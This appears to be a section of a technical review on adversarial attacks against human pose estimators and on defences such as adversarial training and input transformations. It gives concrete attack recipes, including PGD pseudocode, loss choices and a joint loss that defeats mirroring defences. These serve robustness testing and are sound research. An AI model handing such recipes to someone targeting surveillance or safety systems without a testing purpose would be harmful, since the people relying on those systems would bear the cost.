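Shah and colleagues built universal perturbations from 25,925 MPII training images, using batches of 16 and steps of ε/200. With these patterns applied at a budget of 16, the networks kept an average of 9.9% of their score on new images and 6.4% on the images used to build the patterns. A pattern built from only 2,500 images still brought the score down to 18%. When enlarged for viewing, the patterns for heatmap networks look like scattered arms and legs, and some networks predicted similar skeletons for quite different photographs. The pattern for DeepPose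 does not resemble a body.

Shah and colleagues say universal perturbations are as harmful as attacks on individual images, because ten steps per image left a similar average relative score at ε = 16, about 8%. A hundred steps per image, however, lowered that score to 0.7%. At ε = 8, the six networks kept on average 37% of their original score under a universal perturbation, 14% after ten steps per image and 2.5% after a hundred. Universal perturbations are therefore a poor substitute for a full attack when testing robustness.

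Perturbations also transfer between networks, though less than the paper's text implies. The text reports a general loss of 30 to 40%, but in the table for image-specific attacks, the target network lost an average of 17% of its score over the thirty pairs of different networks. Random noise lowered the scores of the three largest networks by 3 to 4%. Transferred universal patterns at ε = 16 did more damage, with an average loss of about 31%. They worked best between related networks. A pattern built on the eight-stack hourglass left Attention Hourglass with 42% of its score and DLCM with 47%, but left Chained Predictions and DeepPose with about three quarters.

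The figures for universal perturbations should be treated with some caution, because twelve entries in the transfer tables are identical to two decimals at budgets of 8 and 16, so at least one table must contain copied values. Even so, transfer depends heavily on the substitute network, and surviving perturbations made on an unrelated network is a very easy test for a defence. An attacker without access to the weights would do better to build the perturbation on a close relative of the target, or on several networks at once.

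### Why a larger loss can leave the peak in place

The attacks so far all maximise squared error, which is the training loss, and hope that PCKh falls as a result. A heatmap with only five cells is enough to see how that can fail. The ideal heatmap puts the joint in the middle:

target: [0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0]

output A: [0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0], mean squared error 0.192

output B: [0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7], mean squared error 0.130

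Output A is the target scaled down to a fifth. Its error is large, but its middle cell is still the highest, so the software reads out the correct position. In output B most cells are exactly right, but the last cell is now the highest, so the predicted joint position moves to the edge. An attacker who maximises squared error would prefer A, even though the predicted position is still correct. She would prefer [0, 0.5, 3, 0.5, 0] even more because its error is 0.8, although the correct cell is now the highest by a wider margin.

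The same thing happens at full size. If the ideal bump has a width of one cell, shrinking it to a tenth of its height raises the total squared error by about 2.5 and moves nothing. Halving it and adding a slightly taller false bump far away raises the error by only about 1.9 and misplaces the joint. (Shrinking every bump is not always harmless, because many systems use peak height as a confidence score and discard weak joints. PCKh ignores confidence, but average precision does not.)

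Squared error also gives the attack a poor start. Its gradient for the heatmap cell p is

∂L/∂H(p) = 2(H(p) − H\*(p)) / n

where H is the predicted heatmap, H\* the ideal one and n the number of cells. If the clean prediction were perfect, this would be zero everywhere. In practice the prediction is nearly right, and the direction of the first step comes entirely from its small errors. Cells that are slightly too low go lower and cells that are slightly too high go higher, whether or not that creates a competing peak.

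A targeted attack does not have this problem, because its loss rewards a tall bump in a false position from the first step. It can also lower the ordinary score more than an untargeted attack does. With all eight stacks under attack at a budget of 8, the relative score was 9.1% after the targeted attack and 15.2% after the untargeted one. The targeted attack had 20 steps and the untargeted one 10, so the loss may explain only part of the difference. A better loss also does not make a one-step attack effective. With a single targeted step, fewer than 9% of joints matched the false pose in any network, which is not far above the level at the smallest budget.

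### Losses closer to the score

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recommends that the attacker choose the loss that most damages the evaluation criterion. PCKh itself does not work as a loss because it counts correct joints. A tiny change to the image almost never changes that count, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, proposed a smooth replacement. Let g(y) be the network's score for the correct answer and g(ŷ) its score for a wrong one. The Houdini loss is

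L = P(γ > g(y) − g(ŷ)) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

where γ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and ℓ is the real cost of predicting ŷ when y is correct. The probability is small while the correct answer has a comfortable lead and grows as the wrong answer catches up. The loss never exceeds the real cost and approaches it as the wrong answer pulls far ahead.

To attack a pose estimator, Cisse and colleagues take ŷ to be the highest heatmap cell that lies more than half a head size from the true joint. The gradient then has only two nonzero entries per joint. One lowers the score of the correct cell and the other raises the score of its strongest rival, both with the weight

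exp(−(g(y) − g(ŷ))² / 2) / √(2π)

In the five-cell example, suppose the cells next to the middle still count as correct, so the rivals are the two end cells. For output A, the correct cell leads by 0.2, which gives a Houdini loss of 0.42. For output B, which has the misplaced joint, the correct cell trails by 0.1, which gives a higher loss of 0.54.

Cisse and colleagues tested this on an hourglass network with the 3,000 MPII validation images, taking small gradient steps with no per-pixel cap. The Houdini attack brought PCKh to zero in about 100 steps, but the squared-error attack did not reach a similar level in 300. When the attacks stopped, the root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.0048 for Houdini and 0.0093 for squared error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, which seems likely given the size of these figures, the changes are about 1.2 and 2.4 levels out of 255.

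The advantage nearly vanished for targeted attacks. Moving half the joints to the false pose took almost the same change with either loss, 0.0049 and 0.0050. This is as we would expect from the five-cell example, because a targeted squared-error loss already rewards a false peak and so has less of a mismatch to correct.

A mean change of 1.2 levels is striking next to the hundred-step attacks by Shah and colleagues, which left the eight-stack hourglass with 48% of its score at ε = 1 and 29% at ε = 2. The budgets are not equivalent, since an attack without a per-pixel cap can concentrate its changes where they have the most effect. But the comparison suggests that squared error is adequate at ε = 8, where it eventually breaks nearly everything, and misleading at small budgets, where viewers really cannot see the changes.

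Houdini has a weakness on heatmaps. Heatmap scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, so the weight in Houdini's gradient varies only between 0.24 and 0.40. The attack therefore wastes part of a limited budget on joints whose predicted positions have already jumped across the picture, because they get almost as much weight as those about to jump.

Semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image, has the same problem, but with thousands of pixels instead of seventeen joints. The attack SegPGD gives most weight to correctly labelled pixels at first, then gradually increases the weight of misclassified ones. CosPGD weights each pixel by how closely the network's current output matches the correct label. Both ideas can be applied to pose estimation by weighting joints instead of pixels, although the results on segmentation models may not transfer.

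OKS has a similar weighting. The slope of a joint's term is zero when the joint is in the correct position and largest when the error equals sκ (18.6 pixels for the wrist in the earlier example). At three times that distance, the slope is about a twentieth of its maximum. An attack on OKS would therefore stop moving a joint once it was far from its correct position.

The difficulty is that OKS needs coordinates, and picking the highest cell gives no usable gradient. A common way round this is the soft-argmax, a weighted average of all cell positions:

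p̂ = Σ p · exp(βH(p)) / Σ exp(βH(p))

with a large β to favour the highest cells. It can mislead an attack badly. If a heatmap has equal bumps in columns 10 and 50, the average lies in column 30, where there is nothing at all. The attack then appears to have moved the joint by 20 columns, while the real software may still read out column 10. A tester who uses this loss must compute the reported score with the real readout.

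Black-box attacks avoid the problem because they need no gradient and can use the score directly. Mroczek and Kepski adapted a method that measured the overlap between boxes, making it measure keypoint similarity instead. The same search runs unchanged on top-down heatmap systems and single-stage models such as YOLO-Pose.

Against bottom-up systems such as OpenPose, an attacker can also try to make joints disappear. If all of a person's heatmap peaks fall below the detection threshold, the software misses that person. Lowering the heatmaps achieves this, so output A in the five-cell example becomes the better attack. An attacker can also confine the perturbation to the people in the picture, leaving plain backgrounds, where noise is easiest to see, unchanged.

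Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Vulnerabilities in Digital Human Generation via Adversarial Attacks*, maximise the squared distance between a body model's predictions on the attacked and clean images. This loss needs no annotations, but it is at its minimum of zero on the clean image, so the gradient there is also zero and PGD cannot make progress from that point. Their attack starts instead from noise made by two generative networks, and it raised estimation error by up to 41%, with an average of about 17%. Starting from plain random noise would also avoid the zero gradient. As written, their update limits how far the perturbation may move from the starting noise rather than from the original image, so the final image can exceed the stated threshold. The clipping step should always limit the distance from the original image.

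### A base attack

The following attack combines these lessons for a heatmap estimator scored with PCKh. For each joint, it compares the highest heatmap cell within half a head size of the true position ("near") with the highest cell anywhere else ("far"). Apart from small rounding effects, the estimator misplaces the joint when the far cell is higher, so the sign of the difference between the two values indicates whether PCKh counts the joint as correct.

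```
input: image x, true joints y, budget ε, steps T, restarts R
best ← x
best_score ← score(x)

repeat R times:
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
    clip x + δ to [0, 255]
    for t = 0, 1, ..., T − 1:
        H ← heatmaps from every stack for x + δ
        for each stack k and visible joint j:
            near ← highest value of H[k, j] within half a head of y[j]
            far  ← highest value of H[k, j] anywhere else
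            m[k, j] ← far − near
        L ← sum over k and j of min(m[k, j], 0.1)
        α ← (ε / 3) · (1 + cos(π · t / T)) / 2
        δ ← δ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to δ)
        clip δ to [−ε, ε], then x + δ to [0, 255]
        s ← score(round(x + δ))
        if s < best_score:
            best ← round(x + δ)
            best_score ← s
        record best_score for this step

output: best, and the recorded scores
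```

**Loss.** The cap of 0.1 stops the attack from using more of its perturbation budget on a joint once the false peak has a clear lead, and the attack resumes on that joint if the lead shrinks. In a network such as DLCM, the sum should include only the stacks that predict joints. If the deployed system averages the heatmaps with those of a mirrored image, the attack has to do the same. For a network that regresses coordinates, the distance between the predicted and true joint can replace m, with a cap slightly above half a head size. At least one restart should use a targeted loss, with the cell of a false pose in place of "far", because targeted attacks sometimes lower the ordinary score further.

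**Step size.** The first step is ε/3, and later steps shrink towards zero. Shah and colleagues found a range of step sizes that worked best for untargeted attacks, and ε/3 is its lower end. Their targeted attacks worked best with steps about a third as large, so a targeted restart should begin near ε/8. These values come from six networks and one loss, so the tester should try a few others on her own model.

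**Steps and restarts.** The evidence supports using at least 100 steps, and five restarts are a reasonable starting point. Random starting points protect against a run that gets stuck. If five runs on the same image end with very different scores, more restarts are needed. Five restarts of 100 steps on the MPII validation set require 1.5 million gradient computations, so tuning the settings on a few hundred images first is sensible.

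To check that the attack has converged, the tester should run it with 1, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps and plot the score against the number of steps on a logarithmic axis, with one curve for each loss. For the eight-stack hourglass at ε = 8, the published scores are 75%, 20% and 3.5% at 1, 10 and 100 steps, so the score is still falling at 10 steps. The attack is long enough once tripling the number of steps changes the score by less than about one point and no other loss gives a lower score.

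A second plot, of the score against the budget, catches tuning errors. The attacker's best result can never get worse as the budget grows, yet some results in the published tables break this rule. After 100 targeted steps, 95% of DLCM's joints reached the false pose at ε = 2 but only 82% at ε = 4. Either the first figure is a mistake or the attack at ε = 4 missed perturbations that had been found at ε = 2. The drop is smaller for DeepPose, whose target PCKh after 20 steps fell from 80 at ε = 8 to 73 at ε = 32. The attack's step size grew with the budget and had probably become too coarse to hold the joints on the chosen pose.

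## Training a pose model on attacked images

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the software attacks the network as it currently stands, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

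The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the worst version of each image within the budget, with the weights fixed. The minimum outside is ordinary training on those worst versions. *RobFR* (2020), a face recognition benchmark, describes the procedure as alternating between the two until the weights converge.

In practice, a few PGD steps approximate the exact maximum, and the weight update treats the resulting perturbation as a constant. This is valid at the exact maximum, where the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The justification fails when the inner attack is weak, and the network can then learn to resist the perturbations found during training while remaining vulnerable to stronger ones within the same budget.

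### The loop for a heatmap network

```
input: training crops with joint labels, budget ε = 4,
       inner steps k = 5, step size α = 2

start the backbone from a robust ImageNet classifier

for each batch:
    rotate, scale and flip the crops, and move the labels with them
    x  ← the resulting crops
    H* ← ideal heatmaps for the moved labels
    δ  ← random values between −ε and ε
    clip x + δ to [0, 255]
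    repeat k times, with the weights frozen:
        L ← squared error between heatmaps(x + δ) and H*,
            summed over every supervised stack
        δ ← δ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to δ)
        clip δ to [−ε, ε], then x + δ to [0, 255]
    L ← the same squared error for the final x + δ
    update the weights along the gradient of L
```

The attack has to come after the rotation and scaling, because resampling would otherwise blur the perturbation and the network would train on a weaker attack than intended. The attack does not change the target heatmaps, since a faint perturbation does not move the joints.

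### Loss, steps, budget and mix

The loop uses squared error for both the attack and the weight update, even though attacks with squared error often raised the loss without moving the peak in the last section. The best loss for an attack is not necessarily the best one for training. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, trained segmentation networks with the ordinary training loss, then tried the losses that had worked best in their attacks, and got no improvement. One of those losses gives almost no weight to the pixels that the network gets most wrong. This helps an attacker move on to other pixels, but it makes training largely ignore the errors it most needs to correct.

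The capped loss in the base attack has the same defect, because its gradient vanishes once a false peak leads by 0.1. The weight update for a pose network should therefore keep squared error. It is less clear which loss the inner attack should use. A network trained only on squared-error attacks may learn to keep its correct peaks tall without learning to suppress false ones. If the base attack lowers the trained network's score much further than a squared-error attack does, it would be sensible to try the capped loss in the inner attack for some batches. There seem to be no results for pose models that show whether this helps.

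Five steps of 2 levels can move a pixel value across the whole permitted range from −4 to +4, while two steps cover only half of it. Pose networks probably need more inner steps than classifiers, since squared-error attacks on them converge slowly. Summing the loss over all stacks partly makes up for a short attack. The final test should use many more steps than training does. *PatchGuard* (2025), an image anomaly detection method, trains with 10 PGD steps and tests with 1,000.

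Croce and colleagues used a budget of 4 levels, the usual value for robust classifiers on ImageNet. That budget also suits pose estimation fairly well, because changes of up to 2 levels are invisible to most viewers but changes of up to 8 are not.

The loop can also include the clean images, with a weight λ:

(1 − λ) · L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, x + δ, y)

*PatchGuard* trains on both kinds of image in this way. A smaller λ should make the model more accurate on ordinary photographs but less robust. The extra term also adds one more pass through the network for every batch.

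### Cost, and starting from a robust backbone

Each inner step needs a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update needs one more of each. With k inner steps, training takes about k + 1 times as much computation as usual. The standard HRNet schedule runs for 210 epochs, or passes through the training set. With five inner steps, it would take as much computation as 1,260 ordinary epochs, and with ten, as much as 2,310.

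Segmentation networks, like pose networks, usually start from a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Croce and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training in segmentation by starting from a classifier that was already adversarially trained, and giving only the remaining layers random weights. The table shows the share of correctly labelled pixels on Pascal VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs, for UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. The attacked scores are the worst results from three attacks of 300 steps each. The cost column is (k + 1) times the number of epochs.

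| Backbone start | Inner steps | Epochs | Cost in ordinary epochs | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 | 9.3 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 22.0 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 28.1 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 | 4.6 |
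| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 | 23.7 |

The network in the first row has excellent clean accuracy but practically no robustness, even though it was adversarially trained. Measuring only clean accuracy would miss this failure. According to Croce and colleagues, the same recipe of 50 epochs and two steps is enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust, so settings that work for classification do not necessarily work for pose estimation.

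Starting from a robust backbone, training with two inner steps for 50 epochs does slightly better at every budget than training from an ordinary backbone with two inner steps for 300 epochs, and it takes a sixth of the computation. That figure excludes training the robust classifier that supplies the backbone, but such classifiers are free to download. When only an ordinary backbone is available, extra inner steps are a better use of computing time than extra epochs. Five steps for 50 epochs gave 65.3% at a budget of 8, while two steps for 300 epochs took three times as much computation and gave 44.1%.

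Pixel accuracy overstates the robustness because large areas of background are easy to label. For the network in the fourth row, mean intersection over union, which averages the overlap between predicted and true regions over all classes, fell from 75.2 on clean images to 64.9 at a budget of 4 and 34.6 at a budget of 8.

Nobody seems to have trained a pose estimator starting from a robust classifier, but it would be easy to do. Croce and colleagues also used a robust ResNet-50, and the simple estimator by Xiao and colleagues is built on a ResNet. ViTPose would need a robust vision transformer, which also exists. HRNet has its own backbone, so someone might first have to train a robust version on ImageNet. Shah and colleagues concluded that ordinary ImageNet pretraining already makes a pose network more robust, though robust pretraining may behave differently.

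### The person detector

Adversarial training of the pose network cannot recover a person whom the detector in front of it fails to box. Shah and colleagues attacked only the Faster R-CNN detector in a top-down HRNet system, using ten steps on a thousand COCO images. The system kept 29.5% of its average precision at a perturbation budget of 2 and 7% at a budget of 8. The pose network received the same perturbed images, so some of the loss may have come from misplaced joints, which adversarial training could reduce.

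The detector therefore needs separate training, which also takes k + 1 passes per update. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) trains detectors for thermal images on new PGD perturbations generated during training. It keeps the checkpoint with the highest sum of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. This rule is also useful for pose networks, provided the images used to choose the checkpoint are separate from those used for the final score.

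The pose network can train on perturbed crops even though a real attacker would perturb the whole photograph. Ordinary bilinear resizing makes each pixel of the crop a weighted average of pixels in the photograph, so if no pixel in the photograph changes by more than 4 levels, no pixel in the crop does either. Training on crops with perturbations of up to 4 levels per pixel therefore covers every such perturbation of the photograph, as long as the bounding box stays in place.

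### Other methods called "adversarial"

Several pose papers use "adversarial" in a different sense. Two papers from 2017, *Adversarial PoseNet* and *Self Adversarial Training for Human Pose Estimation*, train the pose network against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real poses from predicted ones. The pose network learns to produce poses that the discriminator accepts as real. The discriminator does not alter the images, so neither method trains the pose network on perturbed inputs. This training might prevent some absurd predictions, but an attacker can still aim for a plausible false pose.

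AdvMix, from Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness*, does alter the images, though its purpose is to cope with bad weather and poor cameras. The software makes two altered copies of each training image, one with a grid of patches removed and one changed by a set of automatically chosen image operations. A small network called the generator then mixes the three versions with a separate weight for every pixel:

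mixed image = M₀ · I + M₁ · O₁(I) + M₂ · O₂(I)

where I is the original, O₁(I) and O₂(I) are the copies, and the weights M₀, M₁ and M₂ add up to one at each pixel. The generator learns to choose weights that raise the pose network's squared error, while the pose network learns to lower it. A fixed copy of the original pose network serves as a teacher. A tenth of the loss rewards the new network for matching the teacher's heatmaps on clean images, to protect its accuracy there.

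The formula for this is also a minimum over a maximum, so the confusion is easy to make. But the maximum is over the generator's weights, so the opponent can only blend ready-made copies. It cannot, as PGD does, use the pose network's gradient to build a faint pattern for one particular image.

To test AdvMix, Wang and colleagues built three benchmarks, COCO-C, MPII-C and OCHuman-C. They applied 15 natural corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to COCO's validation images, MPII's test images and OCHuman's images of heavily occluded people. Each corruption was applied at five strengths, and a model's score on corrupted images is its average over all 75 combinations of corruption and strength.

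AdvMix raised HRNet-W32's score on corrupted COCO-C images from 53.0 to 55.5 and its score on clean images from 74.4 to 74.7. The bottom-up HigherHRNet gained more, from 39.9 to 45.4 on corrupted images and from 67.1 to 68.3 on clean ones. On MPII-C, the score of a ResNet-50 estimator rose from 77.5 to 82.0. With small 128 by 96 crops, the clean score fell from 66.9 to 66.3.

Part of these gains may come from longer training, since AdvMix starts from a finished network and trains it for another 210 epochs. A comparison of mixing methods is better evidence of what the learned opponent contributes. With accurate person boxes supplied, the standard HRNet-W32 scored 53.3 on corrupted images. Mixing the copies with equal weights gave 54.2, the removed patches alone gave 54.8, and AdvMix gave 55.9. The learned opponent therefore adds one or two points on the benchmark.

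Wang and colleagues did not run PGD or any other gradient attack, so AdvMix's robustness to such attacks is unknown. There is little reason to expect much robustness, because snow and blur, unlike gradient attacks, do not depend on the network's weights. *PoseBench* (2024), a later benchmark, also deals with corruptions, and examines the effects of pretraining and input resolution.

### Stable heatmaps, and the missing PGD test

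In *Improving Robustness for Pose Estimation via Stable Heatmap Regression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) changed heatmap training in three ways to stop hand keypoints from jumping between nearly identical video frames.

First, they multiply each heatmap by itself as a matrix. This preserves the shape of a single smooth bump but gives several bumps different weights, which is meant to make one dominate. Second, they replace the usual target bump with a sharper one, whose height is multiplied by 0.7 with each cell of distance from the peak, and train with a cross-entropy loss. Third, they add a penalty when a corrupted copy of an image gives a different heatmap from the original, with extra weight on the highest cell.

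Each part has a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The matrix product favours bumps near the heatmap's diagonal, whether or not they are correct. For example, if a true bump with a width of two cells is at row 20 and column 30, the formula that Zhang and colleagues derive for Gaussian bumps implies that a false bump at row 45 and column 45 would be higher after the product if its initial height were more than about 4% of the true one's. Training with the layer in place may teach the network to avoid such bumps on ordinary images, but an attacker could create them deliberately.

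The sharper bump roughly doubled the gap between the highest and second-highest cells on one dataset and nearly quadrupled it on the other. In a clean heatmap, however, the second-highest cell is usually next to the highest, so a wider gap mainly prevents one-cell shifts, which do not affect PCKh. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the predicted position does not move if this gap is large relative to the change in the heatmap. But the proof treats that change as given, and a white-box attacker would look for the perturbation that maximizes it.

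The model was trained on ten types of corruption and tested on five others. Its score is the area under the curve of correct keypoints for tolerances up to 30 pixels. On RHD, a set of computer-generated hands, the score rose from 42.0 to 67.0 under speckle noise and from 51.5 to 64.8 under Gaussian blur, but fell from 82.2 to 80.3 on clean images. Some of the test corruptions closely resemble the training ones (speckle noise is similar to Gaussian noise, for example), which probably helped. Scores under JPEG compression and colour saturation changed little.

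As a comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a hand-pose network with the method of Mądry and colleagues. Its clean score fell from 82.2 to 81.2 on RHD and from 80.4 to 79.3 on STB, a set of real hand videos. This is very close to the experiment that a defender of pose estimators needs, but the paper gives neither the attack budget nor the number of inner steps, and it tests the network only on natural corruptions. It therefore doesn't show whether the training worked, and the first row of the segmentation table shows that such training can fail without any sign in the clean score.

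No published human pose or landmark estimator appears to have been trained on PGD images and then scored both on clean images and under PGD, although a less well-known one may exist. Recent papers train on PGD images for related tasks such as anomaly detection and infrared object detection. The closest new work on keypoints, Luo's *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), instead tries to prove that a heatmap network is robust. The method bounds all the heatmaps that a set of perturbed images could produce, then searches within those bounds for keypoints that have jointly moved too far. If no such case is possible, the network is certainly robust on that set. Luo describes such proofs as largely unexplored for keypoint detectors.

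### Training on several tasks at once

A cheaper idea is to give the network more to predict. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argue that an attacker who wants to spoil many outputs at once has to follow an average of many gradients, which partly cancel out. For small perturbations, they measure vulnerability by the length of this average gradient. If there are M tasks with equally strong gradients, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, their result reduces to

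vulnerability relative to a single task = √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

If the 17 COCO keypoints were treated as 17 tasks with unrelated gradients, the vulnerability would fall to 0.24 of the single-task value. With a correlation of 0.5 between the gradients, it would fall only to 0.73. A substantial correlation seems likely because joints on the same body share most of the network's features. The argument also covers only an attacker who targets all the keypoints at once. An attacker who targets a single wrist follows only that wrist's gradient, so the other keypoints' gradients don't cancel any of it.

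Mao and colleagues therefore also tested attacks on one task at a time. They used street and indoor scenes with up to 11 tasks, such as segmentation, depth and surface direction. Some tasks involve keypoints, but these are distinctive points in a room, not body joints. When the attack targeted one task, training with a second task improved segmentation by up to 6 points and cut the error of other tasks by up to 23%. Most attacks ran for only ten steps at a budget of 8, but some ran for up to 100 steps at a budget of 4.

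The method is meant to be added to adversarial training, and it reportedly improved adversarially trained networks' scores on both clean and attacked images. Researchers could try this for pose with little extra work by training the network to predict each person's outline as well, since COCO supplies those outlines. It is unknown whether this would help against a strong attack on joints.

### Lost accuracy on clean images

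The usual objection to adversarial training is that it makes the model worse on ordinary photographs. Mao and colleagues describe the drop in performance as significant. In segmentation, the size of the drop depends on the dataset and the network. On Pascal VOC, the best network in the table above scored 92.7% on clean images, compared with 93.4% after ordinary training. The drop was larger on ADE20K, which has more varied scenes. There, the robust network reached a mean intersection over union of 31.7, while the same network scored 36.4 after a two-step training that failed to make it robust.

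Starting from a robust backbone reduces the loss of clean accuracy. With five steps and 50 epochs on Pascal VOC, clean accuracy was 91.9% with an ordinary backbone and 92.7% with a robust one. Adversarial training can even increase clean accuracy, as it did for one action classifier in *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition* (2021), from 86.1% to 89.8%. That classifier takes skeletons as input instead of images, and the attacked skeletons seem to have worked as extra training data, so the result may not hold for photographs.

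How much accuracy on clean images is worth giving up depends on how often attacks occur. On Pascal VOC, the robust network loses 0.7 points on clean images and gains about 89 points on images attacked with a budget of 4, if the ordinary network's accuracy on those attacked images is close to zero. The robust network then has the higher average accuracy once more than about 0.8% of images are attacked. On ADE20K, where pixel accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.5% on clean images and rose from 0.4% to 55.5% on attacked ones, the threshold is about 5%. A home fitness app may never be attacked often enough to reach either threshold. A surveillance system might face few attacks overall and still need the defence, because the attacker chooses which images to attack.

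PCKh could understate how much accuracy a pose estimator loses on clean images after adversarial training, so reports should also give average precision on those images at strict OKS thresholds.

### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for the attacks used in training, but its protection can fade quickly against others. The best Pascal VOC network, trained with a per-pixel budget of 4 levels, got 88.6% of pixels right under attacks at that budget, 71.7% at a budget of 8 and 28.1% at 12. The decline is gradual at first, and most people can see changes of 12 levels, so larger per-pixel budgets are a limited worry for a defence against imperceptible attacks.

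Other kinds of perturbation are more troubling because they can exceed the cap in the training loop above. The local attack by Liu and colleagues changes 4% of the pixels by up to 160 levels, forty times the cap. Attacks that shift pixels slightly in position can also exceed it along any sharp edge.

An experiment with natural corruptions suggests how narrowly training can work. Wang and colleagues added four of 15 corruptions to the training images of an HRNet. Its score rose from 56.2 to 65.6 under snow, but slipped from 66.2 to 65.8 under fog and fell from 57.1 to 52.2 under JPEG compression. Training on Gaussian noise did help with other kinds of noise, so the benefit can extend to similar corruptions. The score on clean images dropped from 76.6 to 75.4.

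An engineer can train on several kinds of attack, for example by choosing a per-pixel, sparse or shifting attack at random for each batch. Each batch still takes about the same compute, but the network trains on each kind less often and may need more epochs. It may also lose more accuracy on clean images. Training will always leave out some kinds of attack, so the test should include at least one of them.

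## Transforming the input and attacking through the transformation

An engineer can add an input transformation to an estimator that someone else trained, often in a few lines of code, without choosing in advance which attacks to defend against. A mild transformation is meant to disrupt the perturbation, which is assumed to depend on exact pixel values, while preserving the person's outline. However, keypoint positions also depend on fine detail, and an attacker who knows the transformation can search for a perturbation that still works after it is applied.

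### Five transformations and their cost in precision

Mirroring may disrupt PGD because PGD tunes each pixel change to the network's response at one particular place. The network responds a little differently to the mirror image, so the same changes may no longer combine to mislead it. Mirroring barely reduces precision if the software aligns the heatmaps correctly, but Huang and colleagues found that common code does not.

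Smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ along a single row of pixels, a perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8 disappears, because 8/2 − 8/4 − 8/4 = 0. A perturbation of +8 along the whole row passes through at full strength. Smoothing also softens the edges that mark small joints. For a person of scale 150 pixels, an error of three pixels lowers an eye's term in the OKS sum to 0.92 but leaves a hip's above 0.99.

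JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, with the coarsest rounding for the finest patterns. Many faint patterns round to zero, whether they come from the perturbation or from real detail such as the person's fingers. In the corruption tests by Wang, Jin and colleagues, who proposed AdvMix, JPEG compression lowered an ordinary HRNet's score by about a quarter. Lighter compression would lower the score less but presumably also remove less of an attack.

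Random resizing scales the crop by a new random factor for each image and pads it back to the usual size, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the network's pixel grid. Shrinking a 256 by 192 crop to seven eighths of its size makes each heatmap cell cover about 4.6 original pixels in each direction instead of 4. The person also looks smaller than in most training crops.

Diffusion-based purification is the most elaborate of the five. It adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses an image-generating network to remove the noise. The restored detail is plausible but not necessarily the same as the original, so a hand could end up a few pixels from where it was.

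Transforming the input moderately reduces classifiers' accuracy on unattacked images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested several transformations on images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. It still got 87.0% right after a 5-by-5 averaging filter, 89.4% after JPEG compression at quality 20, and 95.2% after DiffPure, a widely studied diffusion purifier. These figures probably understate the loss of accuracy for keypoints, because blur that leaves a person recognisable may still shift the predicted position of a wrist.

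### The flipping and smoothing test

Shah and colleagues tried flipping and smoothing the input to their pose networks. Image-specific perturbations cut the score to 5–10% of its clean value, but only to about 70–75% after flipping. Universal perturbations were just as harmful after flipping. They write that smoothing "worked well" against both kinds, but give no filter size or scores. They describe no attack computed through either transformation.

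The flipping figures may not measure a usable defence. Shah and colleagues describe flipping the perturbation, which suggests that they mirrored only the perturbation and added it to the unmirrored photograph. A real defence receives only the attacked image, so it has to mirror the person and the perturbation together. The perturbation then keeps its position relative to the body and might do more damage than these figures suggest. Shah and colleagues also don't report which networks, budget or number of steps they used to get these figures.

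The result for universal perturbations is more informative because it shows that some patterns are harmful in both orientations. The patterns looked like scattered arms and legs, which still look like limbs when mirrored. An attacker can therefore search for a pattern that works in both orientations and tailor it to each image, whereas a universal perturbation is the same for every image.

### Attacking an image and its mirror together

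Always mirroring the input image gives no protection against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker can compute a perturbation for the mirrored photograph, mirror the perturbation, and add it to the original. Mirroring moves the perturbation's pixel values without changing them, so the perturbation stays within the same size limit. The defended system is therefore exactly as vulnerable as the undefended network is on mirrored photographs.

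If the software chooses at random whether to mirror, one perturbation has to work in both cases. The attacker can maximise a joint loss:

L_joint(δ) = L(H(x + δ), y) + L(S(H(F(x + δ))), y)

F flips the image, H gives the network's heatmaps, and S flips the heatmaps back and swaps left and right joints. Each step needs two runs of the network and two gradients, so the attack takes twice as much computation. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) used a loss of the same form for classifiers. It sums the loss over several crops of one image and trains the network on the resulting attacks.

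Most pose software runs both versions and averages the heatmaps. The attack should then average them too:

L_avg(δ) = L(½ [H(x + δ) + S(H(F(x + δ)))], y)

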